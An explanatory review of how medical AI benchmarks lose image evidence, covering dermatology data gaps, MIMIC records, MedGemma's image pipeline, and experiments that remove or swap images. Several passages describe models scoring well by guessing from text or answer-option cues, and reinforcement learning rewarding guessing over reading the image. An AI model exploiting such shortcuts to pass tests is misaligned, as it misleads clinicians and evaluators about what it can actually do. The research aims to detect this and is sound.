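*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that compare dermatology with other specialties under the same conditions. It used questions from the public, collected during a week-long competition at a US university in fall 2024. Thirty-four students and staff asked one of four language models about real or imagined health problems and submitted 212 answers. Nine physicians graded the answers from 0 to 5 for validity and other qualities.

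The median validity score for dermatology was 3, compared with 4 for most specialties with at least ten answers. This may be because people describe rashes badly. A dermatologist can tell very little from "itchy red patches on my arm" and would learn much more from a photograph.

Missing images can't fully explain the low scores, because internal medicine and neurology also had a median of 3. Images matter in both fields, and a neurologist learns much from watching a patient walk, but internal medicine relies heavily on history and laboratory results, which people can put into words. The study doesn't isolate the effect of missing images on dermatology.

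Several features of the competition make the difference hard to interpret. A single physician graded each answer, so a strict grader could have lowered the score of a specialty with few entries. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 140 answers and averaged 3.20 for validity, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 26 and averaged 4.27. A specialty whose questions went mostly to Gemini would look harder for that reason alone. The organizers offered $1,000 to the participant whose submissions received the highest ratings for harm, which encouraged people to look for questions that models answer badly.

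Mingole and colleagues counted a validity score of 3 or more as accurate, so a median of 3 means that at least half of the dermatology answers met their standard. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better on the same questions. The result is weak evidence that dermatology is hard to handle in text, and a good reason to run a larger test in which each patient provides both a description and a photograph.

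### How the images drop out

The audits count tests but don't explain the gap. Much of it comes from how developers build tests from hospital records, starting with what happens in the clinic.

Every radiology case produces an image, because a radiologist needs a scan to report on. A dermatologist can diagnose a rash by looking at it and prescribe a cream without taking a photograph. If the dermatologist does take one, to track a mole or ask a colleague's opinion, it may stay in a separate program or on a phone. A test developer who wants to add images to old records can therefore retrieve the scans, with some effort, but not photographs of most rashes.

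Hospitals often keep scans outside the EHR, so developers have to query another system and match each examination to the right patient and report. They also have to store files far larger than the text. A chest CT may consist of hundreds of images, and the finding that matters may appear in only a few. Unless someone marks those images, developers also have to decide how many to give the model.

#### What public records contain

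Few research groups can export a hospital's records, so most use a collection that another group has cleaned and released. CliniCARE-Bench uses MIMIC-IV, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Several tests of simulated care also take their cases from this collection. The version that Chatrath and colleagues describe covers 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 intensive care stays. Its records come from inpatient wards, intensive care and the emergency department.

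The collection's clinical notes consist of about 331,000 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports, or roughly seven reports for every summary. This is a large part of why radiology is so easy to include in a text-only test. No other specialty in the collection has a comparable supply of its own written findings, already separated from the rest of the record.

The same collection contains very little dermatology. Most people with acne, eczema or a suspicious mole go to a clinic and are never admitted to hospital, so their visits produce no discharge summary. The skin problems that do appear are mostly either severe, such as a spreading infection or a drug reaction, or incidental to the reason for admission. A developer could use these records to write a good question about a drug reaction, but not to build a representative sample of ordinary dermatology.

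Many benchmarks draw on the MIMIC databases, so they share the same limits. Chatrath and colleagues compare CliniCARE-Bench with 22 other tests and briefly describe the data behind each. By their description, 17 of the 22 use at least some real records. Eight of those 17 draw on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, and one of the eight also uses eICU, a database from intensive care units. None of the descriptions mentions images, but they are only a few words long and could easily have left them out.

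The Boston hospital has publicly released chest X-rays as a separate collection, which researchers can link to the written records. This makes chest X-rays an exception in radiology and an unusually popular research subject. Chest imaging was the largest subspecialty in the review by Al Zaabi and colleagues, with 16 of the 67 studies.

#### Privacy

Hospitals have to remove identifying details before they release records. Software can find and replace names, dates and telephone numbers in a note. It makes mistakes, but a reviewer can read the note and see what it missed. Scans need similar treatment, because the patient's name may be in the file's metadata or in the corner of the image, and someone may be able to reconstruct the patient's face from a detailed head scan.

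A photograph of skin is harder to make anonymous because the same pixels can identify the patient and contain the medical evidence. The standard method of anonymizing records under US privacy rules requires a hospital to remove full-face photographs and comparable images. Covering the eyes would hide a rash on the eyelids. Tattoos, scars and unusual birthmarks can also identify someone, and cropping them out may remove the pattern across the body that a dermatologist needs. A hospital may therefore reasonably release the notes and keep the photographs.

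#### Where the answers come from

A test also needs correct answers, and developers look for ones they can collect easily. Hospital records include diagnosis codes, which staff assign to each stay largely for billing. A developer can turn the codes in MIMIC-IV into an answer key for thousands of patients without asking a doctor to read the files.

Codes favor the disease that brought the patient to the hospital. Suppose a man with pneumonia also has psoriasis on his elbows. If the developer uses the first diagnosis on the list as the answer, the case tests pneumonia, and psoriasis becomes background even if a doctor recorded it well. For radiology, the codes lack detail about the image. "Pneumonia" doesn't specify which lobe of the lung was affected, how large the shadow was or whether the X-ray showed it at all. A model could match the code from the fever and blood tests and ignore the chest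 X-ray.

Chatrath and colleagues avoided this method for their answer key. Clinicians wrote criteria for each scenario, and AI models applied the criteria to the full record. The researchers also included cases with misleading administrative codes, so that a model couldn't succeed by relying on the codes. This makes the answers more reliable, but the evidence still has to be in the record's text or tables.

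#### Short notes from clinics

Access to outpatient records would help tests cover dermatology only partly, because the notes can be very short. A hospital stay produces days of notes by several people, who often repeat and correct one another. A visit about a rash may last ten minutes and produce a few lines, such as "eczema, both hands, steroid cream, return if worse". The doctor doesn't need to write a full description because they have seen the hands, and a colleague can look at them at the next visit.

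A dermatology note that records only a diagnosis and a steroid cream for both hands is almost useless as a test case. The model can copy the diagnosis if the developer leaves it in, and without it the remaining details fit many conditions. A long hospital record is easier to turn into a question, because the developer can cut it off at an early point and keep the final diagnosis for the answer key. PhysicianBench partly avoids this problem by using doctors' requests for specialist advice, since a doctor who writes to a dermatologist has to describe the rash for someone who can't see it.

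When developers export patient records, they lose the radiology images but keep the reports that radiologists wrote for other doctors. Dermatology records often contain no image to export and no comparable report, and most dermatology patients are treated outside the hospitals that share their data.

### What the written findings lose

Even when a finding reaches the record, its description may be incomplete. Dermatologists describe a lesion by its type, color, size, border, arrangement and place on the body. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor records each of these six features 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a note contains all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Most lesions can therefore lack a full description even when each feature is usually recorded.

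The features in a real note aren't independent. Doctors write down what supports the diagnosis they have in mind. A doctor who suspects psoriasis, for example, will look for silvery scale and mention it. This selection can make a report of a sign more informative than the sign itself.

An adapted version of the earlier example shows how. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the sign appears in 90 of them and in 90 healthy patients. Suppose the doctor has other reasons to suspect the disease and records the sign for 90% of the sick patients who show it, but for only half of the healthy patients who do.

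- A reader who sees the sign directly finds it in 180 patients, of whom 90 (50%) have the disease.
- A reader who relies on the notes finds it in 81 + 45 = 126 patients, of whom 81 (64%) have the disease.

If both readers diagnose the disease whenever they find the sign, the first makes 100 errors and the second makes 64 (45 false alarms and 19 missed cases). The second reader does better because the notes also convey the doctor's suspicion. A text-only test built from such notes would reward the model for the doctor's judgment, and adding a photograph might seem to help little.

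A model also has to recognize when a record omits the evidence it needs, and a diagnostic score usually doesn't show whether it can. CliniCARE-Bench tests this directly by letting the model answer yes, no, that the record lacks the necessary data, or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. In the kidney scenario, for example, a single normal creatinine value after the scan isn't enough for a "no", since a later value might have been higher.

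Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems, and the best reached the reference answer in 76.1% of cases. Every system gave a definite answer in cases that called for restraint more often than it withheld one in cases with a clear answer. The researchers didn't test this with rashes or missing scans, but the same kind of error would be dangerous there, for example if a model took an unmentioned rash to mean clear skin.

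#### When readers disagree

Two people can also read the same evidence differently, which limits any answer key built from what they write. CliniCARE-Bench shows how often AI systems disagree when reading written records. Its reference answers came from three systems, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which independently judged all 750 cases using the complete criteria for each scenario. All three agreed on 556 cases (74%), split two to one on 183 (24%) and gave three different answers on 11.

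Only those 11 cases were routinely sent for further review, so for nearly a quarter of the benchmark, the answer is the one chosen by two of three systems. Clinicians checked a sample of the answers without seeing the models' answers. The readers in this exercise had identical text and detailed written rules, whereas a radiologist has to find an abnormality on a scan before deciding what to call it, which gives two readers another way to disagree.

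Such disagreement matters for radiology tests because developers often take the original report as the truth. Suppose that the report is right about a finding with probability *r*, and that a model reading the scan is right with probability *a*. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two make their mistakes independently, the model agrees with the report with probability

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

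The second term counts the cases where the model and the report are both wrong and therefore agree. With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.90, the model's measured score is 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. A model that read every scan correctly would score 90%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the report was wrong.

A model that copies the finding from the report would score 100% on the same test, even though the model reading the scan is more accurate than the radiologist. The same kind of leak favored text in Shahid and Iqbal's chest X-ray experiment. To avoid it, developers need a reference from outside the report, such as a biopsy, an operation, the later course of the disease or a fresh reading by several radiologists. Each takes more time and money than using a code or sentence already in the file.

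## How vision-language models read medical images

A vision-language model (VLM) can process a scan or photograph directly, so nobody has to describe it first. But the model works on a much reduced version of the image, and its training may do little to make it use even that. Google's open models are good examples of both problems because Google has published their dimensions and training stages. MedGemma, which anyone can download, is a medical version of the general model Gemma 3.

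### From pixels to an answer

Most developers build a VLM from two networks that already exist, as *SigLIP 2* (2025) explains: a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, and a language model. They then train the combination on tasks that involve both images and text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, and MedGemma has the same architecture. It handles an image in six steps:

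1. Software resizes the image to a square of 896 × 896 pixels.
2. The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 896 / 14 = 64, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
3. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each vector also reflects other parts of the image.
4. The model averages the vectors in each 4 × 4 block, a step known as pooling. This leaves 16 × 16 = 256 vectors.
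5. A projector multiplies each vector *v* by a matrix *W*. The result, *h* = *Wv*, has the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words.
6. The language model receives the 256 results as image tokens, together with the tokens of the question, and writes an answer.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the patch size and the same totals for Gemma 3.

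Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on other tokens, whether they came from the image or the text. Training sets how strongly. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. In the notation of *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the probability of an answer *a* is

p(*a* | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(*aᵢ* | image, question, *a*₁ … *aᵢ*₋₁).

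For example, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token after "The X-ray shows a large left". "Pneumothorax" (air outside the lung) and "effusion" (fluid) would both fit the sentence. The model should use the image to choose between them, but the formula also holds for a model that ignores the image.

Some newer models have no separate image encoder. Gemma 4 12B feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found that this model gained less information from images than a Gemma 4 model with an encoder when both used about 260 tokens per image, though the two models also differ in size.

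### How training links images to words

Encoders such as SigLIP, the one in Gemma 3, learn by matching images with captions or reports. Training adjusts the encoder until each image's vector is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. Zang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning*, use a common form of this objective. If an image has similarity *s*₁ to its own report and *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on to the others, then

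loss = −log [exp(*s*₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/τ)],

where τ sets how heavily the loss penalizes close rivals. Take three reports with similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and let τ be 0.2. The correct report gets a 67% share and the loss is 0.41. If training changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the share rises to 91% and the loss falls to 0.09.

An image encoder trained to match X-rays to their reports can do so without learning anything that the reports leave out. If the radiologist never mentioned a nodule, detecting it doesn't help the encoder match the X-ray to its report. Omissions in reports therefore also weaken vision-language models, which are meant to supply the information that text lacks.

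Google tuned MedGemma's encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, according to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). All but 635,000 of the pairs contained small patches of tissue slides. The rest, about 2%, contained X-rays, CT and MRI slices, skin photographs and retinal images. Google then retrained the language model to work with the tuned encoder, on a mixture in which medical images had a weight of 10%.

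The next stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions. Developers give it an image, a question and a good answer, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. They may also use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for each token.

If a program can check the answers, developers can add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *MedVLM-R1* (2025) argues for this method because models tuned on final answers often overfit their training data and do worse on unfamiliar cases. Google also found that reinforcement learning generalized better and used it for all image post-training of the original MedGemma.

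### A small nodule and a long CT scan

Chest films usually have far more detail than an 896-pixel square can hold. Suppose a film covers 43 × 43 cm, has 3,000 pixels on each side, and shows a nodule 6 mm across.

| Unit | Width on the film | Size of the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 0.14 mm | 42 pixels across |
| Pixel after resizing | 0.48 mm | 12.5 pixels across |
| Patch | 6.7 mm | Slightly narrower than one patch |
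| Image token | 27 mm | 4% of the token's area |

If the nodule falls within one patch, that patch's vector may still represent it strongly, and some of the signal will survive when the model averages the vector with 15 others. Fine features that distinguish a harmless nodule from a cancer, such as a spiky edge, are more likely to be lost because resizing may remove them before the image reaches the encoder.

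Tests of resolution give mixed results. When Google DeepMind raised the input to a small Gemma model from 256 to 896 pixels per side while keeping 256 tokens per image, the score on questions about scanned documents rose from 31.9 to 59.8. But MedGemma's encoder, run at only 448 pixels, did slightly better on chest X-rays than an older Google model that used 1,280, with an average AUROC of 0.844 across 13 findings compared with 0.824. It also did better on lung lesions. The two encoders were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but it does show that more pixels alone don't guarantee a better reading.

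Google DeepMind acknowledges that small objects can disappear at a fixed resolution. Its remedy, Pan & Scan, cuts a large image into crops and resizes each to 896 × 896 pixels. Cutting the film into four would double the nodule's width to 25 pixels but use 1,024 tokens instead of 256.

For one X-ray in the original MedGemma report, MedGemma described a large left pneumothorax, a chest tube and "a possible nodule in the right upper lobe", but the radiologist had reported multiple nodules in the right lung that were highly suspicious for metastases. One case isn't enough to tell whether lost resolution caused the error.

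A CT scan also takes many tokens. At 256 tokens per slice, a 300-slice scan would take 76,800. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports a limit of 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens, to keep memory use manageable during training. For a longer scan, the software picks 85 evenly spaced slices, so it leaves out 215 slices (72%) of a 300-slice scan.

The chosen slices are about 3.6 positions apart. With slices every millimeter, a 6 mm nodule would appear in at least one of them, but a nodule visible on only two slices would fall between the chosen slices about 44% of the time. The 85 slices may also have to cover several versions of the same scan that software has processed differently. Two versions of 300 slices each would roughly double the spacing.

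Google also has to compress the brightness of each slice, because the encoder accepts only 256 levels per color channel. It uses red for everything from air to bone, green for soft tissue and blue for the narrow range that includes brain tissue and fresh bleeding. Radiologists measure density on CT in Hounsfield units. One level of red covers 8 of these units, while one level of blue covers about 0.3, which preserves small differences where Google expects them to matter most.

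The results on CT are still poor. Google's own test had equal numbers of scans with and without each condition, so guessing would score 50%. MedGemma 1.5 scored 61.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a general Google model, scored 61.0%. The answer key came from written reports, and Google counted a condition as absent if the report didn't mention it, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

Other developers process the scan as a volume. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) presents a three-dimensional model for CT and compares it with others, including M3D-LaMed, for which the researchers resized every scan to 32 × 256 × 256 points. This reduces a 300-slice scan to 32 layers. Zang and colleagues instead encode each slice separately and combine the results with attention. They had tried averaging the slices, but this blurred subtle lesions.

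### Why a model may neglect the image

Even if the image tokens contain information about the nodule, the model may answer without using it. One reason is that the language network is much larger than the vision network. The smallest Gemma 3 model that accepts images has about 3.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for language and 417 million for vision. The largest has about 27 billion parameters for language but the same vision encoder.

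MedGemma's scores suggest that a larger language model does not always improve accuracy on medical images. With the larger model, accuracy on written exam questions rose from 64.4% to 85.3%, but accuracy on skin photographs barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%. Accuracy on retinal images did rise, from 64.9% to 75.3%. A larger language model can make better use of what the image encoder supplies, but it also becomes better at guessing the answer from the question.

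The medical training data may add to the problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DrVD-Bench*, note that most image-report pairs give a diagnosis but omit the steps of finding and describing the lesion. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 41% on questions about lesions and 48% on diagnosis, where guessing would score about 25% on either. The questions may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only weak evidence that the model reached some diagnoses without finding the lesion.

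Reinforcement learning can reward this behavior. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a study of general images, uses a typical scheme: 0.3 points for an answer in the right format and 0.7 for a correct one. Suppose a medical model can identify a disease from the X-ray 55% of the time and guess it from the patient's age and symptoms 60% of the time. If the format is always right, then

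- reading the X-ray earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685 points on average;
- guessing from the text earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.720.

During training, a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer reached by reading the image. Training will therefore favor guessing, although reading the image is the skill worth improving.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found signs of this in a model trained by reinforcement learning on medical images. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of its answers that changed when the researchers swapped the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. They used only 400 questions, so the gain in accuracy amounts to about nine answers.

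*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its answer changes after a misleadingly similar image replaces the right one. A model that ignored the image would not earn this reward. But the replacement has to call for a different answer, or the reward would encourage the model to change a correct diagnosis for no reason.

Developers disagree about whether to keep training the encoder at this stage. Zang and colleagues froze theirs to save computing power, and the model missed subtle findings until they trained all the parts together. *SigLIP 2*, which deals with general images, reports that freezing has essentially no effect on quality. Google froze the encoder for MedGemma 1.5, but had already tuned it on medical images for the earlier version. If an encoder hasn't learned to distinguish two kinds of lesion before it is frozen, training the language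 model for longer can't make up for that.

### Training data for medical reasoning

Several groups have tried to improve the models by training them on worked explanations, usually called reasoning traces. For *OctoMed*, Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 8 million examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for text questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote those for image questions, with up to 16 attempts at each question. The researchers kept only the traces with correct final answers and used these to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning.

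OctoMed averaged 67.3% on five medical image classification datasets, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4o and 51.0% for the much larger MedGemma 27B. OctoMed could outperform GPT-4o, its teacher, because the correct labels came from the original datasets. On questions that required more reasoning about images, GPT-4o scored higher, 58.1% to 50.4%.

The filter has the same weakness as an answer-based reward, because a trace that describes the image wrongly still passes if its diagnosis is right. The smaller model is then trained on that trace. Fifty-four percent of the examples contain no image. Ossowski and colleagues also limited images to the equivalent of 512 × 512 pixels, a size at which the 6 mm nodule would be seven pixels across.

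One set of experiments suggests that written reasoning does little for perception. Reasoning can't restore detail that is missing from the image tokens. Of two models trained on the same 100,000 examples, the one that wrote out its reasoning scored 38.2% on image questions that needed several steps, compared with 23.1% for the one that answered directly. But the direct model was slightly better at classifying images, 65.5% to 63.3%.

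*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tried to tie the reasoning more closely to the image. Its dataset has about 450,000 examples, including 196,000 from figures in biomedical articles. For each of these, the model OctoMed drafted an explanation from the image, the question, the correct answer and the article's text about the figure. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then removed unsupported statements and put the explanation in a fixed order: the type of image and the area of interest, the visible evidence, its clinical meaning and the answer. GPT-5 rejected explanations that didn't fit their sources.

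The researchers fine-tuned a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on this material and then applied reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 49.6% to 60.1%, with most of the gain coming from fine-tuning alone. On the researchers' own benchmark, which came from the same source as the training data, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 78.5%. Average accuracy on the other six rose from 50.0% to 57.0%, and on the two least like the training data it rose only from 29.0% to 32.5%.

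An internist reviewed 100 of the benchmark's cases, confirmed every answer, and found every explanation faithful to the image's context. This is good evidence that the examples are accurate. But writers usually choose article figures that show a finding clearly, so a model trained on them gets little practice at searching an ordinary scan that may be normal.

### General models, medical models and image tools

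A hospital that wants AI to read images can use a large general model, a smaller model trained on medical data, or a language model that calls specialist image tools.

OpenAI, Google and other large developers offer general models, which have the broadest knowledge and don't require a hospital to train anything. Google Research and Google DeepMind recommend models like Gemini for users who want the best overall performance and have no special constraints. The main drawback is the amount of computing these models need, which in their 2025 comparison was up to 500 times as much as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma.

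Google is also a leading advocate of medical models, which a hospital can run on its own computers and either keep unchanged or adapt to its own images. Microsoft researchers developed LLaVA-Med, and Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed Lingshu (*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, 2026). The table gives Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3 VL, a general model about the same size as MedGemma. All scores are out of 100. Chest X-ray scores are F1, which falls with both missed findings and false alarms, and the rest are accuracy.

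| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions, with and without images | 74.4 | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| Skin photographs | 84.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| Tissue slides | 59.1 | 70.0 | 41.8 |
| Retinal photographs | 63.4 | 76.8 | 41.9 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 51.2 | 48.2 | 33.5 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 46.9 | 48.4 | 34.6 |

Medical training helps a small model, since MedGemma beat Qwen3 VL on every image test in the table. Its lead over Gemini on retinal photographs is less impressive, because Google trained MedGemma on almost 200,000 images from the same collection. MedGemma and Gemini each won on one of the two chest X-ray sets, which Google had kept out of the original MedGemma's training. Gemini was far ahead on the expert questions.

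Specialization can also weaken a model's general knowledge. The original 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 39.1% on a general knowledge test, down from 43.6% for the Gemma model it came from. Medical models may also need further training for each new task. On one unfamiliar set of tissue images, MedGemma's F1 score rose from 32.8 to 94.5 after Google fine-tuned it on examples from that set. Google says hospitals shouldn't use MedGemma without first fine-tuning it for their own purposes.

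The tool-calling design tries to combine the strengths of general and specialist models. A large language model takes the history, sends the chest X-ray to a specialist model, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Google suggests using MedGemma as a tool alongside larger models. The smaller version suits that role better than running the process, because it had difficulty following the instructions in a text-only simulated clinic. A hospital could replace one tool without retraining the rest, and staff could check each tool's output separately.

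The drawback is that the language model again relies on a description, as it does with a machine's one-line reading of an ECG. If the X-ray tool misses the nodule or has no label for it, the language model has no image to check. It can query the tool again, but only if something in the history suggests a nodule. Giving the language model the image as well would let it check for findings the tool missed, but this would use more tokens, and the model might simply repeat what the tool wrote.

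## Experiments that take the image away

Researchers can check whether a test measures image reading by asking a model the same questions with and without the images. If accuracy barely changes, the model can get most of the answers from the text alone, and a high score is poor evidence that it can read a scan. Researchers have also replaced the images with blank ones or with images of a different disease. These experiments expose weak questions well, but they reveal less about how a model uses an image when it has one.

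### Removing the images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with one or more images. They used 743 questions from an NEJM quiz and 1,141 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). They picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image, because the text is little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score 20% on these.

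The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without images for five of the models, which OpenAI and Google released in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 image-required questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
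| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

Without the images, GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions but less than 4 on the JAMA questions. Much of the difference comes from the questions themselves. Three clinicians rated each benchmark independently and judged that a reader could solve most JAMA cases from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images, even though every question comes with one.

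On the image-required questions, GPT-4o often declined to answer and asked for the image or a description of it, while GPT-5 usually picked a disease. Scoring by accuracy favors GPT-5's approach, and GPT-4o's 3.4% is the worst score in the table. But GPT-4o's behavior is arguably the best, because it would be more useful to a doctor whose scan had failed to upload.

A drop in accuracy without images gives only a minimum for how much the images helped. On the image-required questions, GPT-5 answered 116 of 175 correctly with the images and 66 without them, so the images must have turned at least 50 wrong answers into right ones. The true number could be as high as 109, the number it got wrong without images, if the images also misled it on many questions that it had guessed correctly. GPT-5 may also have read the images on questions it got right both times, so the 66 correct answers without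 images don't show that it ignored the images when it had them.

Gu and colleagues didn't ask doctors to answer without the images, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-5's 37.7%. Doctors who have taken many exams can also guess well from a list of options.

### Specialist exams and newer models

*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in April and May 2025 on 233 questions from Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists, with and without their images, which were mostly CT and MRI. o3 did best in both conditions. It answered 168 questions correctly (72%) with images and 156 (67%) without, although radiology exams should be harder to pass without images.

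Chance could explain the 12 extra questions that o3 got right with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 25, from 137 to 162, which chance is very unlikely to explain. GPT-4.5 gained 17, but that result was barely significant, and the evidence is weaker still because the researchers made eight such comparisons. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did slightly worse with images. The benefit of images therefore varied a great deal between models on the same exam.

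o3's small gain doesn't mean that it couldn't interpret the images. One question concerned a man in his thirties who had briefly had trouble speaking. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described a brain tumor that took up little contrast dye and contained small calcifications, and both identified it as an oligodendroglioma. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the dye uptake wrongly and chose lymphoma. Two radiologists rated the models' explanations for 92 questions without knowing which model had written them, and gave o3 median scores of 4 and 4.5 out of 5.

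Images help less on student exams. In *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* (2026), Requena, Rizzi and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4.0 on 218 questions from a Brazilian exam in spring 2025. It scored 73% on the full questions and 74% without the images. However, almost a fifth of the "images" were tables, and general medical students need less skill with scans than radiologists do.

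Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used blank images to test whether models could solve the OpenMedReason benchmark from text alone. All five models lost about a quarter of their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.0% to 54.9% and GPT-5 mini from 67.7% to 50.4%. Both still answered more than half the questions correctly, though part of that was luck because some questions are yes/no. An internist reviewed 100 of the questions and confirmed that the evidence shown was enough to answer them, but this does not establish that the images were necessary.

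Blank images worsened the models' written explanations more than their answers. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues scored each explanation against a checklist of the observations, medical facts and inferences needed to justify the answer. With blank images, overall scores fell by 30% to 51%. Scores for observations fell by 41% to 76%, while scores for general medical knowledge fell by only 19% to 26%. A benchmark that grades explanations this way can detect a missing image better than one that grades only the chosen option.

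Image-removal tests have also included newer models. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used 286 image questions from Poland's specialist exams, including scans, heart tracings and clinical photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.0% with the full questions. On a subset with human answers available, it scored 77.8%, compared with 70.1% for the doctors taking the exam.

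The researchers classed 140 of the questions as depending mainly on the image. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 73.6% of these correctly with the image and 54.3% without it, where random guessing would score 20%. When they stopped it from reasoning before answering, it scored 72.1% with the image and 42.9% without. Reasoning added two correct answers with the image and 16 without it, so on these questions it mostly helped the model guess when it couldn't see the image.

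*TeleMedBench* (2026), a newer test of online consultations, includes models from autumn 2026 but provides little evidence about the effect of images. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 23.4% of cases with images allowed and 22.4% with text only. Many of the 579 cases have no images, and for those *TeleMedBench* counted the same consultations in both totals. It also left 39 cases out of the text-only version because text couldn't replace the visual evidence, so the one-point gap excludes the cases in which images matter most.

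### How a model can be right without looking

A model that answers correctly without the image may be using the patient's history, as a doctor would. It may also be using a shortcut, a cue that leads to the right answer without the evidence the question was meant to test.

One of the Polish questions shows a head CT of an injured patient and asks which of five statements about the injury is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth attributes the bleeding to torn veins at the surface of the brain, which usually cause a different kind of bleeding. Anyone who knows both conditions can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan. Such clues may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol answered 42.9% of the exam's text-only questions correctly when Pokrywka and colleagues showed it the five options but not the question.

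Gu and colleagues looked for such cues in their 175 image-required questions by replacing from one to all four of the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell step by step from 37.7% to 20.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since unrelated diseases are easy to rule out by looking at the image.

The useful information must have been in the original set of options, because GPT-5 should still have done better than chance if it had only remembered which diseases tend to be correct answers in this quiz. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the disease that has most in common with the others. The quiz is online, so GPT-5 could also have memorized whole lists of options.

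Shuffling the order of the options had a less certain effect. GPT-5 got ten fewer answers right without images, which Gu and colleagues attribute to learned patterns in where the correct answer appears. But it got eight more right with images, for no obvious reason, so a change of about this size could be noise.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six medical image benchmarks containing 7,706 questions. A panel of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the image, question text and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. The researchers then edited questions to remove one cue at a time. In 306 questions the correct option was longer or more specific than the rest, and making the options similar in length and specificity lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The edits may also have made some wrong answers more plausible, which would make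 the questions harder for anyone.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, the model outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

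The text model had learned patterns in this benchmark's questions, such as which answers tend to follow which wording. Neither the radiologists nor the leading models had practiced on 100,000 similar questions, so the result isn't evidence that the text model has greater knowledge of chest X-rays. It does show that a model can outscore radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. Other models trained on the public questions could learn the same patterns without their developers intending it.

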